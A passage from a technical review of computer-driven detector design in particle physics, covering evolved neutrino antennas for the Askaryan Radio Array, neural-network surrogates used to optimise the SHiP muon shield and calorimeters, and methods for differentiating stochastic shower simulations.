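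Finally, the antenna has to fit down a hole 15 centimetres wide. *Using Genetic Algorithms to Evolve Antenna Gain Patterns with Greater Sensitivity* (Reynolds, Rolla and Fahimi, 2023) gives the diameter of ARA's vertically polarised antenna as 13.9 centimetres. The hole limits the antenna's width but leaves plenty of room for length.

### The genetic algorithm

The group presented its plan in a 2018 talk, *Evolving Antennas for Radio Detection of Ultra-High Energy Neutrinos*. *Using Genetic Algorithms to Optimize Antenna Designs for Improved Sensitivity* (Machtay, Rolla and Patton, 2023) describes the version that produced the first full antennas. Each antenna has two cones separated by a 3-centimetre gap. Its six genes are the inner-end radius, length and opening angle of each cone. The radius may not exceed 7.5 centimetres anywhere, and each cone must be between 37.5 and 140 centimetres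 long.

The program draws the first generation at random from the permitted ranges. It then scores every antenna and selects parents for the next generation. In roulette selection, an antenna's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so one that scores 5 is only 25% more likely to be picked than one that scores 4. In tournament selection, which is stricter, the program picks a few antennas at random and keeps the best one. Both methods give weaker antennas some chance, which stops the population from becoming uniform too early.

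Crossover combines the genes of two parents. A child might inherit a long upper cone from one and a wide lower cone from the other. Mutation changes a gene by a random amount, usually small. Some versions also add new random antennas. In a run that began in September 2023, for example, each generation of 50 antennas contained 36 from crossover, 8 new ones and 6 unchanged copies, according to the project's online logbook (Weiler, Wells and others, 2025).

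Scoring takes two simulations. A commercial program, XFdtd, calculates the antenna's gain in each direction and at each frequency. AraSim, ARA's own simulation, then uses these gains in place of those of the existing antenna. *Sensitivity of the As-Built Askaryan Radio Array to Ultra-High Energy Neutrinos* (2026) sets out its steps: it generates neutrino collisions, computes the radio pulses, follows them through the ice, and applies the response of the antennas and electronics, including noise and the trigger. The score is the effective volume,

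[VΩ]eff = 4π V_ice × N_detected / N_simulated,

where V_ice is the volume of ice in the simulation and 4π covers all directions. A score of 5 km³ sr (cubic kilometres times steradians, the unit of solid angle) means that the station would detect as many neutrinos as a perfect detector watching 0.4 cubic kilometres of ice in every direction. The score is therefore directly proportional to the number of neutrinos detected, which is what the physicists want to increase.

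### The first evolved antenna

The first complete run produced 31 generations of 50 antennas, or 1,550 designs. The best had an effective volume of 5.2 ± 0.2 km³ sr, compared with 4.38 for ARA's existing antenna. *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity* (2021), a preprint, reported a 22% improvement, although these two scores imply about 19%. The improvement was 11% in the peer-reviewed journal version, published in 2023. If the existing antenna scores about 4.4, an 11% improvement is roughly 0.5 km³ sr, only about two and a half times the uncertainty in the preprint.

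The winning antenna is lopsided. Its upper half is 90 centimetres long and almost a cylinder, with a radius of 2.1 centimetres at the inner end and an opening angle of less than one degree. The lower half is half as long and starts from a radius of only 3 millimetres, but opens at 5 degrees. Both halves are much narrower than the hole. The next-best antennas look almost the same. Of the 30 genes in the top five antennas, only three differed from the winner's by more than 5%.

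ARA's antenna responds equally to signals from above and below, but the evolved antenna's asymmetry makes it more sensitive to signals from below at 400 megahertz. The evolved antenna's peak gain is also higher, by one or two decibels at low frequencies and a few at high ones (three decibels is a factor of two). In a simulation of 30 million neutrinos, the extra detections came mainly from pulses arriving from 10 to 40 degrees below the horizontal.

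This helps because of the geometry of the radio cone. Suppose a neutrino descends at 30 degrees and interacts deep in the ice. Ignoring the bending of radio waves in the ice, the upper edge of its cone rises at 56 − 30 = 26 degrees, so an antenna higher up receives the pulse from below. Few detectable pulses come from steeply overhead, so lower sensitivity in that direction misses few of them.

### Freer shapes and noisy scores

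Machtay and colleagues next let the sides of the cones curve outwards or inwards. They replaced the opening angle with two coefficients, A and B, so that the radius at a distance x along the cone is Ax² + Bx + r, where r is the inner radius. The best curved antenna in the logbook scores 5.71 km³ sr.

Reynolds and colleagues left out the antenna's shape altogether and evolved the gain pattern itself, to find out how much any antenna could improve ARA. They described the pattern as

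G(θ) = 1 + a₁Y₁(θ) + … + a₁₂Y₁₂(θ),

where θ is the angle from the vertical and the Y functions are standard wave patterns on a sphere. Each of these patterns averages to zero over all directions, so the average gain stays at 1 whatever the values of the twelve coefficients. With 20 patterns per generation, the search found its best one in generation 12, and this pattern detected more neutrinos than ARA's antenna from nearly every direction. But each pattern was the same at all frequencies, which no real antenna achieves, so it's not yet a reliable upper limit.

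In the most recent neutrino run, the program also chose the parts. *Designing Optimized Antennas for Science Applications Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes antennas made of up to seven cuboids, cylinders, cones and spheres. Mutations could add, remove or replace a piece or move a whole branch to another side, and crossover could swap branches between parents. This is a small layout search, limited to one component, and every design starts from a single electrical connection with metal on either side.

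After about 10,000 designs, the best antenna scored 5.613 ± 0.1 km³ sr, higher than ARA's antenna. Although the rules allowed elaborate shapes, the search soon produced ones similar to the earlier lopsided double cone. Four of the five best antennas have a cuboid on one side of the connection and a cylinder on the other. Two searches with different building rules produced much the same shape, which is better evidence that the asymmetry helps than either score alone.

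The ranking is less certain. Scores from 1.2 million simulated neutrinos have an error of about 0.2 km³ sr. If 50 antennas were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 0.45 too high by chance, or 10% of the reference antenna's score in the first run. Antennas that score well by chance then become parents and pass on genes that are no better than average. To limit this, Rolla and colleagues raised the sample to 3 million neutrinos after about 6,000 designs and scored the whole population again, and the top scores fell slightly. The five best are still within 0.17 of each other, too close to rank reliably when each score has an error of 0.1.

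In 2026 the group published a more general version of its software. In *ECLIPSE*, Foreback, Weiler and colleagues (2026) used it to evolve a space antenna, aiming for high gain in some directions, low gain in others, and few parts. The scoring did not involve neutrinos. They ranked designs with NSGA-II, the algorithm also used in the ECCE tracker search, and ran just under 80,000 evaluations in two weeks on a supercomputer. Two of the resulting designs had a gain of about 3.8 decibels in the desired directions, roughly what engineers expect from a pair of simple antennas working together.

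### From simulation to hardware

Evolved antennas can work when built. Reynolds and colleagues trace the idea for GENETIS to an antenna that NASA evolved for its Space Technology 5 satellites, launched in 2006. Hornby and Rodriguez-Arroyo report that engineers built and tested the best designs from two genetic algorithms. When the mission's requirements changed, the team evolved new antennas, then built and tested prototypes within a month, according to Tech Briefs.

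GENETIS has moved more slowly. In its 2021 preprint, the group announced that the university would 3D-print the best antenna and compare it with the simulation. Any design that doubled the sensitivity of ARA's antenna would then go into the ice for further tests. No design has come near that goal. In the summer of 2023, the group was still designing a circuit board and adding plastic-style supports to its computer model. On 2 June 2025, Weiler wrote in *Building Status 06/02/2025* that the team was "almost to where we can start the physical building". The group's August 2025 and January 2026 papers report only simulated antennas.

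Connecting an antenna to its cable may cost more sensitivity than small errors in its shape. If the impedance of the antenna, Z_a, differs from that of the cable, Z₀, part of the signal reflects back. The reflection coefficient is

Γ = (Z_a − Z₀)/(Z_a + Z₀),

and the share of the power lost is its square. An antenna of 150 ohms on a 50-ohm cable has Γ = 0.5 and loses a quarter of the power. The first run ignored this loss. When the team included it for the antennas of generation 23, scores fell by an average of 1.2 km³ sr, or 0.6 with a matching circuit that corrects the mismatch at 200 megahertz. The best antenna fell from 5.25 to 4.00 even with the circuit, which is below the 4.38 of ARA's antenna.

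That comparison is unfair to the evolved antenna, because the team had not subtracted the same loss from ARA's score. Even so, the loss of 1.25 is larger than the advantage of 0.87 in the original scores. The September 2023 run included the mismatch so that evolution would favour shapes that match the cable without help. Rolla and colleagues say their 2025 run also used this "realized gain", but they define it by the power the antenna accepts, which would leave the mismatch out, so it's unclear how much of the loss the score of 5.613 includes.

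The evidence about errors in the metal itself is indirect. An error of 1 millimetre is less than 0.3% of the shortest wavelength in the simulated band, so dents of that size in the outer surface probably matter little. Near the gap, where the lower cone has a radius of 3 millimetres, the same error would change the radius by a third and could alter the impedance.

According to the logbook, the team also tested sensitivity to shape by accident when it replaced the antenna's curves with straight segments to make it easier to build. The first attempt lowered the score from 5.71 to 5.11. The second, which a computer fitted as closely as possible to the curve, lowered it to 3.81. These changes in shape are far larger than manufacturing errors, but the closer fit performed much worse, so an engineer can't judge by eye which deviations are harmless. A direct check would be to vary each gene by the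 expected manufacturing error and run AraSim again, much as Cisbani and colleagues estimated tolerances for their mirror.

Installation also makes antennas differ. *First Array-Wide Search for Diffuse UHE Neutrinos with the Askaryan Radio Array* (2025) describes new measurements of ARA's antennas in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio echoes. The team measured the upper and lower vertically polarised antennas as separate types because different numbers of cables run through them. *The First Array-Wide Diffuse Flux Search for UHE Neutrinos* (2026) explains that ARA now uses such measurements in its simulation. In the first GENETIS comparison, by contrast, the gains of both antennas came from XFdtd simulations.

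Future arrays will also need antennas that factories can make in large numbers. *Antenna design studies for the Radio Neutrino Observatory in Greenland (RNO-G)* (Lagunas Gualda, 2026) describes a redesign of that observatory's antennas for mass production, intended for the planned IceCube-Gen2 detector at the South Pole. The redesign has to preserve or improve sensitivity and help locate the source of each neutrino. The GENETIS score is based only on the number of neutrinos detected, so a search for antennas for such an array would also need to score designs on cost and on how well they help determine a neutrino's direction.

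## Searching with neural copies of the simulation, 2020 to 2025

Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary algorithms work from scores alone, with no direct information about which changes would improve a design. The gradient of the score supplies that information:

∇S(D) = (∂S/∂p₁, ∂S/∂p₂, …, ∂S/∂p_K).

Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the score rises when one parameter increases slightly and the others stay the same. A program can use the gradient to adjust every parameter at once in the direction that raises the score, then recompute the gradient and repeat. Engineers train neural networks with billions of weights this way, so the 42 parameters of the SHiP muon shield should not be too many, but the gradient is difficult to obtain.

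### Why Geant4 gives no gradient

Geant4's use of random numbers makes it hard to differentiate. If an absorber plate becomes a tenth of a millimetre thicker, most simulated particles behave almost as before, but a few that did not interact before now do, and their showers develop quite differently. The output therefore jumps, and ordinary differentiation does not account for these jumps.

A team could estimate the gradient by simulating two designs for each parameter, with its value slightly raised in one and slightly lowered in the other. For the SHiP shield this takes 84 designs per step, so 5,000 simulations would allow only about 60 steps. The scores are also noisy. Suppose each score has a random error of 1 point, and a small change to one magnet improves the true score by 0.1. The difference between two scores then has an error of 1.4 points, which is 14 times the effect. Reducing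 the error to the size of the effect would take 200 times as many simulated particles.

Researchers in detector design first trained a neural network to imitate the simulation and differentiated the network instead. A neural network is a chain of smooth functions, so software can apply the chain rule from the output back to the inputs and obtain all the derivatives in one pass. If the design parameters are among the inputs, this pass gives the gradient. Some groups have since tried to differentiate the simulation itself.

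### Generative models as fast simulations

Physicists already had a reason to build neural imitations of Geant4, because it is slow and they need many simulated showers. These networks are generative models, which turn random numbers into new examples that resemble the training data.

The early neural copies were generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network produces showers while a second learns to distinguish them from Geant4's, and the first improves until the second can hardly tell them apart. According to Figalli and colleagues, GANs imitated finely divided calorimeters orders of magnitude faster than traditional simulation. Normalising flows, which came next, turn random numbers into showers through reversible steps, so they also give the probability of each shower.

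Diffusion models are the most recent type. During training, a program adds noise to a simulated shower in many small steps. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Surrogate for Detector Simulation and Design with Diffusion Models*, write the result after t steps as

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

where x₀ is the clean shower, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks as t increases. The network learns to predict ε. To generate a shower, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step.

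*CaloChallenge 2022* (2024) compares about 15 submissions on each of four calorimeter datasets, and each dataset has at least one model of every main type. But a network that imitates one fixed detector can't be used for design, because it doesn't take the geometry as an input. Some groups are working on more general models. *Generalizable Foundation Models for Calorimetry via Mixtures-of-Experts and Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning* (2026) cites one for several detectors and another for all kinds of calorimeter shower.

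### Local Generative Surrogate Optimisation

Figalli and colleagues trace gradient-based detector design to Local Generative Surrogate Optimisation, or L-GSO, which Shirobokov, Belavin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Black-Box Optimization with Local Generative Surrogates*. The surrogate in L-GSO is a generator G that takes the properties x of an incoming particle, the design D, and a list of random numbers z, and outputs what the simulation would record for that particle. A Gaussian process, by contrast, usually models only the final score.

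Training G for every possible design would take far too many simulations when there are dozens of parameters. L-GSO trains it only for designs close to the current one:

1. Choose a set of designs within a small box around the current design, spreading them evenly over the range of each parameter.
2. Simulate a sample of particles in each of them.
3. Add the results to a record, and retrieve any earlier results that lie inside the box.
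4. Train the generator on these results.
5. Use the generator to estimate the gradient at the current design.
6. Move the design a short step in the direction that lowers the penalty, centre the box on the new design, and go back to step 1.

In step 5, the program generates outputs for K particles and averages the derivatives of the penalty R:

∇R̄(D) ≈ (1/K) Σ ∇_D R(G(x_k, z_k, D)).

The random numbers z_k stay fixed during differentiation, so the output changes smoothly with D. The generator does not have to be very accurate. If its gradients point roughly the right way, the design improves on average, and the next round corrects some of the errors. Shirobokov and colleagues trained their GANs for only 15 passes through the data.

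They first tested L-GSO on mathematical functions with added noise. Bayesian optimisation was fastest on a problem with two parameters. It struggled on a strongly curved function of ten parameters, where L-GSO was about as fast as estimating the gradient from pairs of designs. L-GSO did best on problems with 40, 91 and 100 parameters in which only a few combinations of parameters were likely to matter. The score in the 100-parameter problem depended on ten combinations. The generator learned such patterns from fewer sampled designs than there were parameters.

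The SHiP shield may well be a problem of this kind, since the search by Kurbatov and colleagues sped up once its surrogate assumed that few parameters matter. But L-GSO is very sensitive to the size of the box. Shirobokov and colleagues found a good size by trying many values on the test functions, which would take a lot of computation with a detector simulation.

### A lighter shield for SHiP

For the 42-parameter SHiP shield, the generator took a muon's momentum, direction, charge and starting position and predicted where the muon would cross the detector plane.

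Each muon that hit the sensitive area added a penalty. For a positive muon at position y, in metres, it was

R = √[(5.6 − (y + 3))/5.6],

which falls from 1 at y = −3 to 0 at y = 2.6. The formula for negative muons is the mirror image. Unlike a simple count of muons, this penalty changes when a muon lands a few centimetres nearer the edge, so it has a useful gradient.

L-GSO used roughly 5,000 simulator calls, about as many as the earlier Bayesian search. Shirobokov and colleagues then simulated both shields with a larger sample of muons that the L-GSO search had not used.

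| | Bayesian optimisation | L-GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Total muon penalty | about 3,000 | about 2,200 |
| Length | 35.44 m | 33.39 m |
| Weight | 1,270 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

The new shield has a penalty about a quarter lower and weighs 17% less. The penalty depends on position, so this does not mean a quarter fewer muons. The comparison also favours L-GSO somewhat, because L-GSO minimised only this penalty, while the score in the Bayesian search also included weight. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the L-GSO shield is also lighter.

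Both results come from a simplified geometry, and neither shield in the comparison is a human design. The collaboration did not adopt the 1,050-tonne shield. A year later, *The SHiP experiment at the proposed CERN SPS Beam Dump Facility* still used the 1,400-tonne shield from Bayesian optimisation as the baseline.

*Global Optimisation of Black-Box Functions with Generative Models in the Wasserstein Space* (2024) later used a different generative surrogate to search for designs of a 22-parameter version of the shield. The search produced a smaller shield, but its protection against muons was suboptimal.

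### A calorimeter with the reconstruction in the loop

L-GSO's score came directly from muon positions. In a calorimeter, software must first convert the signals into an energy, and the best software depends on the design. The best design also depends on the software, and *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) gives an example from MuOnE, a planned experiment on the scattering of muons by electrons. Replacing its thick target with thin, separated sheets greatly improves the measurement, but only if the software requires the tracks to meet at a common point. The collaboration's early studies reconstructed each particle separately, which would have left little reason to divide the target.

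Schmidt, Kota and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Detector Optimization with Diffusion models*, therefore included the reconstruction in their search program, AIDO. They tested it on a sampling calorimeter with three absorber layers and three layers of scintillator, a material that gives off light when particles pass through. The program could vary the thickness and material of each layer, twelve parameters in all. Absorbers could be lead or iron. Scintillators could be lead tungstate, a dense crystal that costs €2,500 per centimetre of depth in this study, or polystyrene, a plastic that costs €0.01 per centimetre. The calorimeter was limited to a length of 2 metres and a cost of €200,000.

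Each iteration works as follows:

1. Draw 20 designs at random near the current one, and simulate 400 particles in each. Half are photons and half are pions, with energies from 1 to 20 GeV.
2. Train a reconstruction network on all 20 designs to estimate each particle's energy from the signals in the three scintillators.
3. Train a diffusion model to predict these estimates directly from the design and information about the particle.
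4. Follow the gradient of the predicted error, plus penalties for cost and length, until the design reaches the edge of the region where the program trusts the surrogate.
5. Stretch the sampling region in the direction of travel and start again from the new design.

The diffusion model skips the individual energy deposits, so it can be small. The error to minimise is the average of

(E_rec − E_true)² / (E_true + 1),

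where E_rec is the reconstructed energy. The denominator keeps the most energetic particles from dominating the average.

A choice between two materials has no gradient, so the program gives each option a probability and adjusts the probabilities. A scintillator might be 70% lead tungstate and 30% polystyrene during the search. Nobody can build such a layer, and the network predicts its performance by interpolating between the two real materials.

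The search started from a deliberately poor design, in which a thick absorber at the front stopped most particles before they reached a scintillator. Over 220 iterations, or about 4,400 simulated designs, that absorber almost disappeared. The first two scintillators became thick blocks of lead tungstate. The third also started as lead tungstate, but the budget covers only 80 centimetres of it in total. When the design reached that limit, the program switched the third scintillator to polystyrene behind a thick iron absorber.

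An expert would recognise this layout. Dense crystal at the front absorbs photon showers, and a cheaper sampling section at the back catches what is left of the pions. Schmidt and colleagues do not present the design as new, and they explain why they expected lead tungstate in the first layers before giving the results. Their study shows that the method can recover known principles from a bad starting point. They did not simulate an expert's design for the same budget, so the study cannot compare the two. They also recorded the deposited energy without any readout effects.

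The program penalises designs that exceed the limits on cost and length but does not rule them out. Overspending by 10% adds only 0.01 to the quantity the program minimises, while exceeding the length limit by one centimetre adds 10, if the program measures length in centimetres.

Using a reconstruction network in the design search also risks tailoring the detector to that particular network. *End-to-End Optimal Detector Design with Mutual Information Surrogates* (Woźniak, Mulligan and colleagues, 2025) compared two scores for optimizing the layer thicknesses of a similar calorimeter. One was the error of a reconstruction network. The other was mutual information, which measures how much the detector's signals reduce uncertainty about the particle's true energy, regardless of the software used to analyze them. The two searches produced closely matching designs, so the choice of score made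 little difference, at least in this simple case.

### When the surrogate is wrong

A surrogate can be badly wrong about designs unlike those in its training data. Suppose the true score of a calorimeter with plates of thickness t is 10t − t², which peaks at t = 5, and the training data cover only thicknesses from 1 to 3. At t = 2 the score is 16 and rises by 6 per unit of thickness. If the surrogate extends this trend in a straight line, it predicts a score of 52 at t = 8, where the simulation would give 16.

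An optimiser makes such errors more harmful because it moves towards the designs with the highest predicted scores, including those whose scores the surrogate greatly overestimates.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well a diffusion model works on a new detector geometry. They trained it to generate photon showers in calorimeter cells of five sizes. For a sixth size, it put too little energy at most depths. Further training on 10,000 showers from the new geometry corrected most of the average depth profile, but reduced the error in the total energy of individual showers by only 6% at 10 GeV and 20% at 100 GeV. Some of the model's gradients at low and high energies still pointed the wrong way when compared with gradients from pairs of Geant4 simulations, so a step along them would have made the design worse. The group has not yet used the model to optimise a detector.

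Even a surrogate that predicts performance well can give wrong gradients. In *Geometry-conditioned differentiable surrogate with adjoint Monte Carlo sampling for scintillator detector co-design*, Pepa, Marashli and colleagues (2026) studied a block of plastic scintillator with two curved light guides. Their network predicted the light collected from each point of the block to about 3% in designs it had not seen. Its gradients for the block's thickness and the guides' width had the right sign and were accurate to about 9%, but 4 of 12 gradients for the guides' path had the wrong sign.

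The reason is that a gradient's accuracy depends on how the network's error changes from one design to the next. The network's prediction of the total light was typically off by 2.3%. If the error changes by that much over a quarter of a parameter's range, it shifts the slope by about 0.023/0.25 = 0.09. The true slopes for the guide path were at most 0.08, so a shift of this size could hide or reverse them. The slopes for the main dimensions were much larger.

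### Retraining and checking

The usual remedy is to retrain often and change the design only slightly between rounds of training. L-GSO retrains after every step, and AIDO retrains whenever the design reaches the edge of the trusted region. Shirobokov and colleagues also compared the generator's output with the simulation's in each round, so they could adjust the generator if the two diverged. One round of training may be enough when the design has only a few parameters. *Automatic optimisation of a Parallel-Plate Avalanche Counter with Optical Readout* (2025) describes a network trained once on a grid of simulated designs for a gas-filled particle counter.

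Retraining a surrogate requires new simulations each time, so Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, trained a separate program to decide when to retrain. One of its inputs is how much three surrogates with different starting weights vary in their predictions. When the predictions differ, at least some must be wrong. The program needed up to ten times fewer simulator calls than L-GSO on test functions, and it also did better on the SHiP shield. These comparisons exclude the calls used to train the program. In a related task, placing a radio transmitter indoors, it would take about 100 optimisations to save as many calls as the training used.

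Agreement among surrogates is weaker evidence than it seems, because three copies of a network can all give the same wrong answer. When Pepa and colleagues trained their network several times from different starting points, the copies made largely the same errors, with a correlation of 0.7.

The safest check is to run the final design through the full simulation with new particles, as Shirobokov and colleagues did for the shield. Pepa and colleagues recommend their surrogate only for early exploration and the main dimensions. For the final design, they would use a slower but more accurate program that traces light backwards from the sensor and agrees with Geant4 within statistical errors. This program takes 3.6 seconds per design, compared with 1.8 hours for a Geant4 map of similar accuracy. The surrogate takes about 12 milliseconds per design but an hour to build, so it saves time over the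 light-tracing program only in searches of more than about 1,000 designs.

Gradient steps lead to a nearby optimum, and detector scores can have several, so the search can miss a better design. A final simulation can show that the chosen design was overrated, but it can't find designs the search never reached. Starting the search from several different layouts would reduce the risk of missing a better design but require more simulations.

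## Making the simulation itself differentiable, 2021 to 2026

A neural surrogate can give wrong gradients because it differs from the simulation it approximates. Physicists can avoid that error by differentiating the simulation's own code, but then they must handle the random jumps that the surrogate smoothed out.

### One chain from particles to score

The MODE collaboration (Machine-learning Optimized Design of Experiments), a group of physicists and computer scientists, has pursued this approach since 2021. It aims to build a single differentiable program that starts with the incoming particles and ends with a score for the experiment's scientific result and cost (Dorigo, Giammanco and colleagues, 2022, *Toward the End-to-End Optimization of Particle Physics Instruments with Differentiable Programming*).

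In the simplest version, a design D determines the signals x. Software turns the signals into reconstructed quantities r, such as energies, and these determine the score S. The chain rule then gives

dS/dD = (∂S/∂r)(∂r/∂x)(∂x/∂D) + ∂S/∂D.

The last term covers whatever depends directly on the design, such as its cost. The other three factors are multiplied together, so an error in any one of them makes the result wrong.

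Automatic differentiation computes these derivatives, so programmers don't have to work them out by hand. In forward mode, the program stores each number with its derivative, and each operation updates both. Multiplying a by b, for example, also computes ȧb + aḃ, where the dots mark derivatives with respect to a chosen parameter. Forward mode needs one run per parameter. Reverse mode, the method used for neural networks, needs only one pass for all parameters, but it uses more memory because it stores the intermediate results.

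A single chain also allows a team to change hardware and software together, which helps when the best choice of each depends on the other, as in MuOnE. According to *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, the traditional practice is to settle the hardware first. This can miss the best combination. Suppose sensors work best 10 centimetres apart, and the penalty for a spacing h with software tuned to a spacing s is (h − s)² + 0.1(h − 10)². If the software is currently tuned to 2 centimetres, the penalty is lowest when h is about 2.7. Retuning the software to 2.7 then removes the mismatch but leaves a penalty of about 5.3. A program that varies h and s together can reach 10 for both, where the penalty is zero.

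### A photon in a slab

The difficult factor is ∂x/∂D, because the signals depend on random decisions. Consider a photon that enters a slab of thickness t and may convert into an electron and a positron. If photons travel an average distance λ in this material before converting, the probability of conversion inside the slab is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/λ), and its derivative is dP/dt = exp(−t/λ)/λ.

When t and λ are both 1 centimetre, 63% of photons convert, and the probability rises by 0.37 per centimetre of added thickness.

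To simulate one photon, a program draws a random number u between 0 and 1. If u is less than P(t), the photon converts and the result X is 1. Otherwise X is 0. Automatic differentiation treats u as a constant. If u is 0.40, X stays 1 when the slab becomes slightly thicker, and if u is 0.80, X stays 0, so the derivative is zero in both cases. X jumps only if u exactly equals P(t), which has zero probability, so averaging the derivatives over a million photons still gives a slope of zero instead of 0.37.

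Derivatives taken with the random numbers fixed are called pathwise derivatives. They work well when a random number enters the calculation smoothly. For instance, a sensor with measurement error σ records a position x + σz, where z is a random number from a bell curve. The derivative of the recorded position with respect to σ is z.

For yes-or-no decisions, a program can differentiate the probabilities instead. Since dp/dt = p × d(ln p)/dt,

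d/dt E[X] = Σ X dp/dt = E[X × d(ln p)/dt].

Statisticians call d(ln p)/dt the score function, which is unrelated to a detector's score S. In the example, a photon that converts contributes exp(−t/λ)/(λP) = 0.58 per centimetre, and one that does not contributes zero. Because 63% of photons convert, the average contribution is 0.63 × 0.58 = 0.37, the correct slope.

The estimate is noisy because it combines zeros with larger numbers. Measuring the slope to 1% takes about 5,800 photons. If the slab is a hundred times thinner, 99 photons in 100 contribute nothing and the remaining one contributes about 100, so the same precision takes about a million photons.

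Showers make the noise worse. Suppose 10,000 photons enter the 1-centimetre slab together and the output is the number that convert. The estimator multiplies this output by the sum of 10,000 score-function terms, one for each photon, and the result has a spread about 130 times the slope. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average output, before multiplying. This leaves the estimate's average unchanged, because the score-function terms average to zero, but cuts the spread to about 1.4 times the slope.

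Stochastic automatic differentiation, or Stochastic AD, instead compares two histories of the same photon. A photon that has crossed the slab without converting would convert in an extra thickness dt with probability dt/λ. The program follows this alternative history alongside the original and weights the difference between their results by 1/λ. In the example, 37% of photons cross the slab, so the weighted difference again averages 0.37 per centimetre.

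According to Figalli and colleagues, MODE combines pathwise derivatives for the smooth parts of a simulation with score-function terms for random branching.

### A toy shower with one parameter

Kagan and Heinrich tested these methods on their own small simulator in *Branches of a Tree* (2023). A 25 GeV particle crosses a ring-shaped detector and may interact at each time step, with a probability that depends on the material around it. In one version, the particle loses 1 GeV at each interaction. In the other, each interaction splits the particle into two with half the energy each, until the energies fall below 0.5 GeV. A shower can therefore end with at most 64 particles, whereas a 10 GeV electron in a real calorimeter can produce around 10,000.

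The only design parameter was the detector's inner radius, and the goal was for interactions to occur close to 2 metres from the centre. The simulator blurred the material's edges so that the interaction probability changed smoothly with the radius. At a radius of 2.5 metres, 5,000 runs gave the following gradients, shown with the spread of the individual estimates.

| Method | Particle losing energy | Branching shower |
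|---|---|---|
| Stochastic AD | 3.2 ± 4.5 | 2.5 ± 6.4 |
| Score function with baseline | 3.0 ± 6.6 | 2.5 ± 4.4 |
| Score function without baseline | 2.7 ± 17.2 | 2.8 ± 12.2 |
| Difference between two simulations | 3.8 ± 140 | 2.4 ± 75 |

The number of showers needed for a given precision grows with the square of the spread. Taking the difference between two simulations would therefore need almost 290 times as many showers as the score function with a baseline, although a different step size would change this figure. Stochastic AD did worse on the branching shower because the alternative history soon has little in common with the real one. The spread grew by a factor of 1.5 or more when the two histories did not use the same random numbers.

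Kagan and Heinrich then started from a radius of 3 metres and took 500 gradient steps, with only two simulated showers per step. Stochastic AD and the score function with a baseline made good progress towards the optimum, but the other two methods were too noisy to be practical. The study had no reference design, and a simple scan would have found the answer because there was only one parameter. Its contribution was to show that a program can obtain usable gradients from a shower that branches at random.

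### Derivatives of electromagnetic showers

A realistic shower simulation makes far more random decisions, and it is often unclear how to write their probabilities as a function of the design. In *Optimization Using Pathwise Algorithmic Derivatives of Electromagnetic Shower Simulations* (2024), Aehle, Gauger and colleagues therefore used only pathwise derivatives, knowing that these miss the jumps, and measured the resulting error.

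The researchers used HepEmShow, a compact program that simulates the same kind of electromagnetic physics as Geant4 but with a much simpler geometry. The simulated detector was a stack of 50 pairs of layers, each pair made of 2.3 millimetres of lead tungstate and 5.7 millimetres of liquid argon, and the incoming particles were 10 GeV electrons. The program computed how the energy deposited in each layer depends on the beam energy and the thickness of the layers.

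When the simulation included all the physics, the derivatives were too inaccurate to use. The true slope for one layer was about 0.025, but the estimates had errors of around 10,000 even after 24 million simulated electrons. Reducing the errors to a useful size would have taken about 10¹² times as many electrons. The errors came from multiple scattering, the many small deflections of a charged particle in matter. When Aehle and colleagues switched off multiple scattering in the simulation, the derivatives differed from the true slopes by only about 5% in most layers.

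This is surprisingly accurate for a method that gives a derivative of zero for the photon in the slab. Electrons and positrons deposit most of the energy in these showers as they gradually slow down, and that energy varies smoothly: an electron with slightly more energy travels slightly further and deposits slightly more. The pathwise derivative was zero for the small share of energy that atoms release when they absorb photons.

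Forward mode made the simulation 1.8 times slower and reverse mode 5.4 times slower. For a problem with 42 parameters, like the SHiP shield, each step in reverse mode would take about as long as five ordinary simulations, compared with 84 if a pair of designs were simulated for each parameter. Memory use rose from 6 to 195 megabytes at 10 GeV, still a modest amount.

Krupa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Differentiable Radiation Transport and Detector Simulation*, restored multiple scattering and found out where the huge derivatives came from. If a boundary between two materials moves by a small distance Δb, a particle's path to that boundary changes by

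ΔL = Δb/cos β,

where β is the angle between the path and the perpendicular to the boundary. For a particle that crosses almost parallel to the boundary, at 89 degrees, the change is 57 times Δb. A slow particle can also zigzag across the same boundary many times and multiply the effect. In one example, the derivative for a single particle reached 10⁸ MeV per millimetre after 86 steps. Particles that moved backwards across a boundary made up only a few percent of the total but accounted for more than 99% of the summed squares of the derivatives.

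Krupa and colleagues therefore changed how the program computes derivatives, without changing the simulated showers. When a particle crosses a boundary backwards or at more than about 78 degrees, the derivative calculation ignores the geometry's effect on the rest of the particle's path and on all the particles it later produces. This reduced the fluctuations by a factor of about a million. The derivatives with respect to beam energy then agreed with the differences between simulations, but those with respect to absorber thickness were about 25% too small at their peak.

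Both groups tested their gradients by recovering known values. They simulated the energy in each layer for a 10 GeV beam and 2.3-millimetre absorbers, then started searches from other values and minimised the squared difference from those layer energies. Aehle and colleagues recovered the right values in all 16 searches they showed. Krupa and colleagues used lead absorbers, and their 50 searches ended at an average of 9.995 GeV and 2.307 millimetres.

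This test is easier than designing a detector. The gradient of a squared mismatch is proportional to the mismatch, so it is zero at the right answer even if the derivatives are biased. In a design problem, the best absorber thickness is usually where a gain in performance balances a rise in cost. If performance grows with the logarithm of the thickness and cost grows in proportion to it, underestimating the performance slope by 25% makes the absorber 25% too thin. Neither study compared a new calorimeter with a human design.

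Work on Geant4 itself is at an earlier stage. In *Progress in End-to-End Optimization of Detectors for Fundamental Physics with Differentiable Programming* (2023), Aehle, Arsini and colleagues obtained derivatives from a Geant4 simulation of a single particle. *Efficient Forward-Mode Algorithmic Derivatives of Geant4* (2024) describes a faster tool that stores derivatives alongside values throughout the code.

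### TomOpt and the steel ladle

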